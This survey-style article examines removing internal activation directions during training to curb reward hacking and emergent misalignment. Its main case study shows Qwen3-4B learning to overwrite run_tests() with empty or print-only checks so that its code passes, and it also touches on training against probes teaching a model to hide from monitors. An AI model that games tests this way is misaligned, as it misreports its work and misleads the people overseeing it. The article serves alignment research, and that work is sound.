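# Projecting out internal directions during training to stop models from exploiting reward signals

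## Reward hacking, internal directions, and the idea of removing one during training

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task its designers intended. It is common in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The effects can extend beyond training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) attributes a recent intrusion by a swarm of AI agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, largely to misconfigured training environments that the agents had exploited for reward.

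Developers usually respond to reward hacking by fixing the reward signal or penalising outputs that look like cheating. A newer proposal is to find the model's internal direction associated with reward hacking, or with related behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and remove or restrain it during training.

### A model that rewrites its own tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built a coding environment that shows the problem on a small scale. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. In each prompt, they told the model that the function run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that a function of the same name in its answer would replace the real one. An answer with a run_tests() that does nothing therefore passes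 every time.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run the team observed, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked in about 79% of answers on the evaluation problems. Another 14% of answers were correct but still overwrote the function. Some hacks were a bare "return". Others checked a few hard-coded cases, printed results instead of testing them, or supplied wrong test cases to match a wrong solution.

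Models that went through the same training with the loophole closed hacked at a rate of about zero, so practice on hard coding problems does not by itself explain the 79%. The evaluation also used other function names, such as verify_answer, which rules out a memorised habit of typing "run_tests". When the prompt stated explicitly that the function raises an error whenever a test fails, the rate dropped to about 21%. That figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that the prompt's wording considerably affects how far the hack spreads.

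The proxy reward is the score that training uses. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, which here is code that passes the original tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a later version of the environment that gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so an honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5 points. It classifies answers as correct, incorrect, hacked, a failed attempt at a hack, or correct with the function also overwritten.

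Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of such a mismatch. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy favours the worse policy. They also proved that if every randomised policy is possible, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant. Better scoring can narrow the gap but can rarely be guaranteed to close it, which is a large part of the appeal of working on the model as well as on the score.

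Definitions of reward hacking vary somewhat. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the true reward falls below that of the policy before optimisation. In the coding experiments, an individual answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own `run_tests()` but fails the original tests.

### How the shortcut gets reinforced

The coding experiments train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the model produces a group of complete answers, or rollouts, sixteen of them in *Steering RL Training*. GRPO compares each rollout with its group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, write the comparison as

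A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the reward of one rollout and A is its advantage. Training then makes the tokens (the word pieces) of a rollout more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, by an amount that grows with the size of A.

Suppose that one rollout out of sixteen solves the problem honestly, one overwrites run_tests(), and the other fourteen compile but fail. The first two each get a reward of 3.5 and the failures each get 0.5, so the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.99. The honest solution and the hack each get an advantage of about 2.6, so the update doesn't distinguish between them, while each failure gets about −0.4. On a problem too hard for the model, the hack may be the only rollout in its group with a high reward, which raises its advantage to about 3.9.

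Guo and colleagues scored code and mathematics with fixed rules, such as running the code against test cases, because they had seen models hack learned reward models during large-scale training. The run_tests() loophole shows that a model can also exploit a fixed rule if its output can reach the code that applies the rule.

The arithmetic also explains why problem difficulty matters. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times. Without an intervention, every run on their standard problems, of which the untrained model solved about 20%, ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, only 60% of runs did. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used the same point values and a similar loophole with two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but they wrote real checks that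 their own solutions failed. They went back to solving problems honestly for a while, then returned to rewriting the tests after about step 25, this time with print statements that cannot fail. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update, the models returned to rewriting the tests sooner.

Qwen3-4B almost never hacks before training, whereas the other two models attempt it from the start. The other two therefore provide many more examples of hacking from which to find a "hacking direction" in advance.

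### What a direction is

A language model handles text token by token, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe one layer in two steps. With x as the vector that enters the layer,

x̃ = x + Attn(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

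Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Since both components only add to the vector, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The numbers in the vector are called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each token's vector has 5,120 activations and passes through 48 layers.

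Many concepts appear to vary along a line in this space, and the usual way to find the line is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, average each set's activations, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit vector, v. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They repeated it at every layer and at several token positions, then chose the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts.

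The choice of texts determines what the vector captures. Wu and Tang used 60 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut. They left programming out of the sentences so that the vector would not capture coding vocabulary. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averaged over 50 pairs of good and bad answers and warns that the resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style.

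Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, guards against this by having the model process the same response twice, once after an instruction that presents the speaker as reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as careful. Because the response is identical, any difference in its activations must come from how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf then keeps the four strongest axes of difference for each topic, which together define a subspace, instead of using a single direction.

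### Deleting a direction

Activation projection, also known as directional ablation, removes the part of an activation that lies along v:

h' = h − v(v·h)

Here h is the activation, and v·h is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The part of h along v is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), and subtracting it leaves h' = (1.6, −1.2). The dot product of v with h' is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so a later layer that computes this dot product gets 0. Removing a subspace repeats the subtraction for each of its perpendicular axes.

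Projecting out v also changes any skill whose direction is not perpendicular to v, even if nobody intended to change it. In the example, if a useful feature lies along the second coordinate, the projection changes its value from 2 to −1.2.

Steering and capping are milder operations. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations. Capping subtracts only the amount by which the component along v exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the vector (4, 2) would become (2.2, −0.4), and an activation already below the threshold would stay the same. Meek and colleagues apply capping to a finished model while it is answering, without changing the weights.

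When projection is applied during training, the model computes its answers without the direction v, and the gradient flowing back through the projection also loses its component along v. Earlier layers therefore receive no training signal at that point for writing along v, because nothing downstream can use it. If the projection covers only some layers, the others can still read the direction and learn from it. Gradient projection is a different operation that subtracts a chosen component from the weight update and leaves the activations unchanged.

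Much of the evidence on these methods comes from supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to imitate example answers. Those examples stay the same whatever researchers block inside the model, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material. A change inside the model therefore also changes which rollouts it produces next, and any hack that works still receives a high proxy reward. Both kinds of training often use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

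The best-studied target in supervised fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found troubling behaviour unrelated to coding, including claims that humans should be enslaved.

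Researchers can also read concepts from activations with probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from activations whether a property, such as hacking, is present. An SAE is a separate network that splits activations into many parts, called SAE latents, most of which are inactive at any moment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects a set of latents tied to misalignment and penalises changes in them during fine-tuning.

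### The argument for removing a direction during training

The case for the approach rests on six premises. Each could fail while the others hold.

1. The behaviour has a direction. Some line or small subspace must go with hacking across many prompts and many forms of the hack. Qwen3-4B's hacks ranged from empty functions to invented test cases, and they may not share one internal cause. Research on refusal, a chat model's declining of a request, gives a mixed precedent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, yet removing one direction computed from a mixture of eleven kinds suppressed refusal broadly. Hacking could likewise have a common component together with parts peculiar to each form.

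2. Researchers can find the direction before training or early in it. At a rate of 0.09%, Qwen3-4B yields about one hack or attempt in 1,100 answers, which is little to compute an average from. General sentences about shortcuts get around the shortage. Wu and Tang computed their directions again after reinforcement learning and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The concept had hardly moved, even in models that had learned to hack. Their check concerns the way a model represents sentences about shortcuts, however, and a model in the middle of a hack might rely on something else.

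3. Training needs that direction to learn the behaviour. A direction can rise and fall with hacking as a by-product, and deleting a by-product achieves nothing. The test is to remove the direction throughout training and see whether the behaviour still develops, next to a random control, which is the same operation on a random direction or subspace of equal size. Nadaf ran this test in supervised fine-tuning: broad misalignment did not form without the persona subspace, while removing a random subspace made no difference.

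4. Blocking the direction does not just move the behaviour elsewhere. Removing one direction from a space of 5,120 dimensions leaves 5,119, and a hack earns its 3.5 points whichever of them the model uses to produce it. The return of a blocked behaviour through unblocked directions, layers or weights is rerouting. Wu and Tang's models give some reason to expect it under reinforcement learning, since they dropped a hack that failed and came back with one that worked. That was a change in visible strategy, though, and rerouting inside the network needs evidence of its own.

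5. The wanted skill survives. An intervention that stops Qwen3-4B from hacking is of little use if the model also stops learning to program, so the proper comparison is a model that trained without the loophole. Overlap between features is one source of damage. Another is that the altered activations may be unlike anything the network normally handles. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees the projected vector a meaningful place in activation space, and reports a model that fell into nonsense after directional ablation. In Nadaf's experiment, the projection that prevented broad misalignment also abolished the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

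6. The tools for inspecting the model stay reliable. Probes and directions are also a means of checking a finished model for deception, and training that pushes against them may teach the model to represent the same thing in a form they miss. Meek and colleagues keep their monitors out of training for this reason. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes a common belief among AI safety researchers that using interpretability in training is "the most forbidden technique". Nanda disagrees with the taboo and thinks such methods could plausibly be very helpful for safety, but does not know whether their use in training frontier models would do more good than harm.

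## What makes a direction the right one to remove

A direction can relate to reward hacking in three ways. Its average value can rise when a model hacks more, which is a correlation. Its value on a single rollout can show whether that rollout is a hack, which makes it a classifier. It can also be part of the cause, so that changing it changes what the model does. Deleting a direction during training helps only if the direction is part of the cause. Methods that use a direction to decide which rollouts to penalise, or which weight updates to set aside, depend more on classification. Each relationship needs its own test, since a direction can pass one test and fail another.

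### Correlation with hacking

Wu and Tang compared directions for three concepts: taking illegitimate shortcuts, deception, and evaluation awareness (awareness that an automated evaluator will check the output). They built each direction from 60 sentence pairs and kept another 20 for validation. They read the activations at the last token of each sentence, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. All three directions ordered every validation pair correctly.

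The directions differed when Wu and Tang used them to score coding answers during reinforcement learning. The average shortcut score stayed flat throughout training when the loophole was closed, but rose along with the hacking rate in both models when it was open. The deception score rose only modestly, and its values for hacks and for other rollouts overlapped considerably. The evaluation awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini-instruct and hardly moved in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism and much less as deliberate deceit. At least one of their deception sentences closely resembles the hack itself, because its speaker wants to fake correctness so that an evaluator overlooks the flaws.

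The separation was measured with AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. AUC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen rollout that is not a hack, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The shortcut direction reached 97.0, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached between 51 and 57.

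The sentences contain no programming, but they are close to the hack in meaning. In one pair, a metric rewards closing tickets, and one speaker closes them without fixing anything while the other fixes the underlying problem. This is a sensible way to find a direction for gaming a metric, but it makes the formality and verbosity controls rather easy to beat, since neither has anything to do with metrics. Sentences about tests and scores in which nobody cheats would be a harder control.

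### Classifying single rollouts

A direction with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms, because AUC does not depend on how common hacks are. Suppose the scores of hacks and of honest rollouts form two bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 97. A cut-off that catches 90% of the hacks also flags about 8% of the honest rollouts. About 91% of the flagged rollouts are hacks if half of all rollouts are, but only about 10% if one rollout in a hundred is. The same direction could therefore work well late in training, when hacking is common, but poorly at the start, when it would be most useful.

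*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found this problem in agents. It used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of reward hacking, then placed them in a text-based environment with extra actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A monitor used activations at one step to predict whether the next action would be an exploit. It had an AUC of 76.9, but only about 2.5% of next actions were exploits. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest scores caught 68% of the exploits, but fewer than one in ten flagged steps preceded one. Average activation was also an imperfect guide to which models exploited the environment most. The model trained only on hacking examples had the highest average, but a model trained on a mixture of hacking and benign examples exploited the environment more.

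A direction can also sort rollouts for the wrong reason. A small-scale experiment with Qwen3-4B in the run_tests() environment added about four ready-made hacks to each batch for the first 30 steps to speed up training. The model wrote all the other answers itself. A hacking vector determined which weight updates went into an adapter that could be removed afterwards, and hacking on new problems fell from 32% to zero. Hacking also fell to zero with a placebo vector computed from a contrast between vampires and werewolves, and to 9% with a random direction.

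The ready-made hacks came from a different source than the rest of the batch, so a vector could succeed by detecting an answer's source without detecting hacking. Random directions, the standard control in this field, may therefore be too easy to outperform. An unrelated but meaningful direction is a stricter comparison.

The experiment then tested the vectors on rollouts from a run without the ready-made hacks, starting from the first checkpoint at which Qwen3-4B both solved and hacked some problems. These rollouts were on-policy, meaning that the model under training had written them all. The test used the F0.5 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

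F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks, and R is recall, the share of hacks that the classifier flags. The formula gives precision more weight. The experiment used vectors from four places in the model, computed from hand-written pairs of answers, pairs the model wrote itself, the vampire placebo, and the true labels of the rollouts.

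| Examples behind the vector | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Inside the LoRA adapter | Output of the LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Model-written pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No vector computed without labels scored above 0.45, and the placebo scored higher than the hand-written pairs in the weight gradients. The best vector computed from the true labels scored only 0.69. All the vectors were computed with the same simple statistic, though, so a probe optimised on labelled examples might do better.

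It is unclear how far these results conflict with the 97.0 that Wu and Tang report. Part of the gap probably comes from the metric, since F0.5 penalises false alarms on rare hacks and AUC doesn't. The stage of training also differs. One test used a checkpoint at which hacking had just begun, while the other covered training runs in which hacking became the dominant strategy and settled into a recognisable form, with print statements in place of real checks. The source texts were abstract sentences about metrics in one case and mostly code in the other. The choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wu and Tang also reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B when they used their direction as a penalty.

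Another possible reason is where the activation is read. Wu and Tang's analysis refers to the activations of each rollout, but they describe the penalty as using the last token of the prompt. The model has not started its answer at that point, so all sixteen rollouts for a prompt would have the same score, which could not distinguish a hack from an honest answer to the same problem. The 97.0 is therefore much easier to understand if it comes from activations in the answers. But averaging over an answer may dilute the signal, since Meek and colleagues saw only short spikes along their hacking direction just before a hack. Computing both metrics on one set of rollouts, at several token positions, would settle most of these questions.

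### Testing for a cause

A causal test changes the direction and observes the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states the usual standard, which is that adding the direction should induce or strengthen the behaviour and projecting it out should suppress it.

Directions that classify well often fail this test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON and another for plain text. One direction, an average of probes for four conflicts, raised the rate of the targeted behaviour from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the activations raised it to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because probes pick up information along directions that have little effect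 on later layers. Confining the probes to directions with a large effect on later layers made them much better for steering and only slightly worse at detecting the concepts.

The causal evidence on reward-hacking directions is weaker than the correlational evidence. Wilhelm and Kao reduced exploits by steering against their direction, but only in some of the models they trained on mixed data. Wu and Tang reduced hacking by suppressing the shortcut direction while the model generated rollouts, but they did not test a random direction for comparison. The most thorough work on selecting directions by their causal effect studied emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning.

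The selection procedure in *BLOCK-EM* starts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy that fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice has made broadly misaligned. An SAE splits the activations at layer 20 of 32 into about 131,000 latents, and the procedure narrows these down to 20.

The first stage runs both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. For each latent it computes

Δ = average activation in the misaligned model − average activation in the original model.

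It keeps the 250 latents that increase most and the 250 that decrease most. So far this is only correlation, since fine-tuning also changes many latents unrelated to the bad behaviour.

The second stage steers both models with each of the 500 candidate latents. Pushing the original model in the direction of the shift should make it misaligned (induction), and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way should make it behave better (repair). Each latent's score is the sum of the two effects. For example, if steering raised misalignment in the original model from 0% to 10% and lowered it in the misaligned model from 40% to 25%, the latent would score 25 points. The 40 highest-scoring latents from each list advance to the next stage.

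Some latents need a stronger push than others, but pushing any latent too hard makes the output incoherent. The third stage therefore tests a range of strengths for each latent and uses the strongest one at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. The main experiments then keep only latents that show both induction and repair, and rank them by repair.

The extra stages mattered. When *BLOCK-EM* penalised 20 random latents during fine-tuning, misalignment did not fall. Penalising the 20 latents with the largest shifts, without any steering tests, reduced it only partly, and much less than the full selection did. But the procedure needs a misaligned model to start from and prompts that expose the misalignment. A developer could produce such a model in a trial run for a known loophole, but not for a hack that nobody has noticed yet.

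Nadaf avoids this requirement by extracting a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model writes each answer under a neutral instruction, then processes that answer twice more, once as the work of a reckless writer and once as the work of a careful one. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer in each case and subtracts the careful average from the reckless one. Twelve prompts and 24 layers give 288 difference vectors for each of four topics (medicine, finance, sports and code). The four strongest axes of these vectors form that topic's subspace.

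To compare two such subspaces, Nadaf uses

overlap = (1/4) × the sum of cos² θ over the four principal angles,

where the principal angles θ measure how far apart the two subspaces point. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across topics it averaged 0.513. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, so the observed value is some 657 times higher. Even code, the topic that seems furthest from giving reckless advice, shared most of its subspace with the others.

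The persona subspace might capture writing style instead of recklessness, so Nadaf also built subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal and casual. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. The remaining 18% is far more than expected by chance, so deleting the persona subspace also removes a little of the model's representation of style.

As Nadaf points out, none of this geometry shows that the subspace causes anything. The causal evidence comes from interventions. Adding the subspace to the original model at increasing strengths, without changing any weights, raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about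 a third of the misalignment. A direction's importance in a finished model is therefore an uncertain guide to its importance during training, and the choice of what to remove should be based on tests during training where possible.

### Directions that different models share

A direction for misbehaviour can be found in advance only if different training runs share it. In emergent misalignment, at least, separately trained models change in largely similar ways. Nadaf compared three models that others had fine-tuned, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

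Another experiment on Qwen2.5-14B tested this by intervention. A direction found in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice was removed from a different model, which was fine-tuned on extreme sports and had far more adapters. The second model's misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, so the direction helped cause misalignment in a model that wasn't used to find it.

In the same work, training the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which adds multiples of one fixed direction to the residual stream, was enough to produce emergent misalignment. The adapter's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction computed from average activations at that layer, but the changes the two directions caused in later layers had a similarity of 0.42. Two almost perpendicular directions can therefore lead to similar behaviour, and deleting one of them at one layer does not necessarily block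 the other.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found shared features in GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. Its selection method, a kind that *BLOCK-EM* later adapted, narrowed 2.1 million SAE latents to 1,000 by activation shift and then to 10 by steering. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the study's tests did not yet detect any misalignment.

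The toxic persona latent may be linked to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues found it more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This correlation in one kind of model doesn't show that the latent was needed for learning to cheat.

### Sycophancy, deception and the need for several dimensions

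The direction found for sycophancy depends on the examples used to define it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three behaviours, using only questions to which the model knew the answer: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. In early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along any one of the three directions changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

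Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, got a less encouraging result with a cruder contrast. He subtracted average activations for agreement from those for disagreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added the result at layer 8. He gave the model both sides of each question and counted it as sycophantic on topics where it agreed with both. Steering reduced agreement on these topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in distinct subspaces, but the steering direction projected equally onto both.

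The two findings are compatible. Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues also considered whether the user was right. The early layer may have contributed too, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement hardest to tell apart there. A direction labelled "sycophancy" may therefore largely represent agreement, and removing it during training could teach a model to dispute true claims. Both studies steered models that were already trained, so neither shows what would happen during training.

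Deception directions are harder to assess. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography and found that it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than deception. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the hypothesis that truth has no universal direction, only a range of directions from general to domain-specific. If so, a deception direction found in one setting may work in closely related settings and fail in others. The weak deception scores in the coding experiments are another reason to doubt that removing such a direction would stop a model from rewriting its tests.

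A subspace of several dimensions can cover more forms of a behaviour than a single direction. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, it recommended more illegal actions but made no more factual errors. Steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors, so removing only the toxic persona would probably leave some of the misbehaviour in place. The various forms of the run_tests() hack may also need more than one direction, but the tests on coding rollouts described here used single directions. Each added dimension also removes something the model may use for legitimate work, as the overlap between persona and style shows.

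## Projecting activations during fine-tuning

The most direct way to use a chosen direction or subspace is to delete it from the activations throughout training, but not when the model is in use. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They found candidate directions with an SAE or with principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which activations vary most, then interpreted them and projected out the unwanted ones during supervised fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

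The interpretation step is essential. Nadaf points out that deleting the leading principal components without interpreting them also removed the misalignment, but destroyed performance on the intended task. The search also needs a model that has already become misaligned, since the directions come from comparing that model with the original.

### What the projection removes

Nadaf's experiment shows how the operation works in practice. It projects at the outputs of layers 18, 24 and 30 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At each of these layers, up to four perpendicular unit vectors span the persona subspace. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Q, the projection is

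h' = h − QQᵀh.

This formula extends the one for deleting a single direction to several directions at once. The projected activation has no component along the four axes, whatever the text, so the next layer cannot use them to distinguish a reckless writer from a careful one. The other 5,116 dimensions are unchanged. The projection covers every token because attention could otherwise copy the removed information from a token that still had it.

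Training then works backwards through the network to find how each activation affects the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. Let g' be the gradient of the loss with respect to h'. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is

g = (I − QQᵀ)ᵀg' = g' − QQᵀg',

where I is the identity matrix. The transpose makes no difference because QQᵀ is symmetric. The derivative of the projection is therefore the same projection, and the gradient loses exactly the component that the activation lost. For example, with the single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and g' = (1, 2), the dot product is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 × v leaves g = (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along v.

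The projection removes the gradient along the deleted directions, but the weights' output along them can still change. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the final update can regain a small component along those directions. The projection deletes whatever this adds during training, but the loss does not push it back to zero.

The projection also leaves gaps between layers. Layers before 18 can still write along the deleted axes and read from them, as long as the result leaves layer 18 along other axes. Layers 19 to 23 can reconstruct the deleted information from traces elsewhere in the activation and write it back. The projection at layer 24 deletes it again, but no projection deletes what layers after 30 write back. Projecting at every layer would close these gaps but remove more of what the model normally uses.

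Nadaf turns off the projection before testing the model. The later layers then receive whatever the weights write along the four axes, a component that was missing throughout the adapter's training. This could make the model less coherent. It is also a stricter test than leaving the projection on, because any misalignment that the projection had only hidden could now appear.

### Preventing misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B

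Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with a LoRA adapter, in three runs with different random seeds. Each resulting model answered eight standard questions 50 times each and 75 further questions four times each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded nonsensical answers.

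Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. When the persona subspace was projected out during training, none of the 2,100 answers was misaligned. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%. The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3 with the persona projection, so removing the projection after training did not make the model incoherent.

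The projection suppressed misaligned answers throughout training rather than just delaying them. A quarter of the way through, models trained without it gave misaligned answers 30.0% of the time, while models trained with it gave none, then or at any later check. After two passes through the data instead of one, the rate was 25.3% without the projection and 0.024% with it. On another dataset, of dangerous advice about extreme sports, the projection reduced the rate from 25.9% to zero.

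One alternative explanation is that the projection interferes with the model's ordinary character as a helpful assistant. The persona subspace overlaps considerably with a direction that represents this character (average cosine similarity 0.565). To test this, Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the persona subspace and repeated the training with what was left. The overlap does not explain the result, because the rate of misalignment was again zero and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary fine-tuning.

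The random control is weaker than it looks because it removes considerably less of the activation than the persona subspace does, despite having the same rank. A random four-dimensional subspace captures less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length. Nadaf also used only one random subspace for all three runs. The experiment therefore shows that the persona subspace matters more than an arbitrary one, but not that it matters more than other subspaces the model uses heavily. A subspace for writing style, built in the same way, would be a stricter control. The loss of the narrow behaviour also suggests that the projection may have blocked something broader than misalignment.

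### A second test, on insecure code

Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt as having run the same operation at two other model sizes, but they report projection during training only on Qwen2.5-32B. The other result comes from projecting a direction out of a model of the same size after training.

In the training experiment, Drake and Eberstadt used a LoRA adapter to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On every forward pass during training, they projected a single direction out of the activations in late layers 49 to 53, then removed the projection for testing. The direction was the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Finding it required models that were already misaligned, as it does in concept ablation fine-tuning but not in Nadaf's method.

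Across three seeds, ordinary fine-tuning made 4.8–5.5% of answers misaligned. The projection reduced this to 0.8–1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4–6.0%. The projected model still wrote insecure code nearly as often as the model with the random direction removed.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the effect as the removal of a shortcut. They pushed the original model's activations along the persona direction while it processed the training examples, and measured how the loss changed. On insecure code the slope was −0.52, so moving towards the misaligned persona made the examples easier to predict. For a random direction the slope was about zero. A small adapter can therefore reduce its loss easily by shifting activations towards the persona. When that direction is projected out, the adapter has to learn the coding habit separately.

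The experiments with adapters of different sizes fit this account. Misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest adapter (rank 1) to 1.3% with rank 64, which has more capacity to learn the habit on its own. The slope is weaker evidence because it was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the apparent shortcut is unrelated to the code being insecure.

It is hard to say why some misalignment survived in this experiment and none in Nadaf's, because Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction instead of up to four, worked in later layers, and used a larger model and different data. Insecure code produced hardly any misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B when they tried it, so a projection would have had little to prevent. On openly bad medical advice, they tested steering away from the direction instead of projecting it out, and this increased misalignment. The two experiments are fairly good evidence that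 projection can prevent emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, at least within one family of models.

### Projecting only while the model answers

Projecting during training takes more work than projecting afterwards, so the difference in effect matters. Nadaf applied the persona projection at the same three layers of a published model that was already misaligned, while it generated answers. Misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of 36%, with a wide confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Projecting out a random subspace had no effect. Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, this time updating all its weights instead of training an adapter.

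| Experiment | When the projection applies | Misaligned, no projection | Misaligned, projection | Misaligned, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, 14B, financial advice | During fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf, 14B, published model | While answering | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
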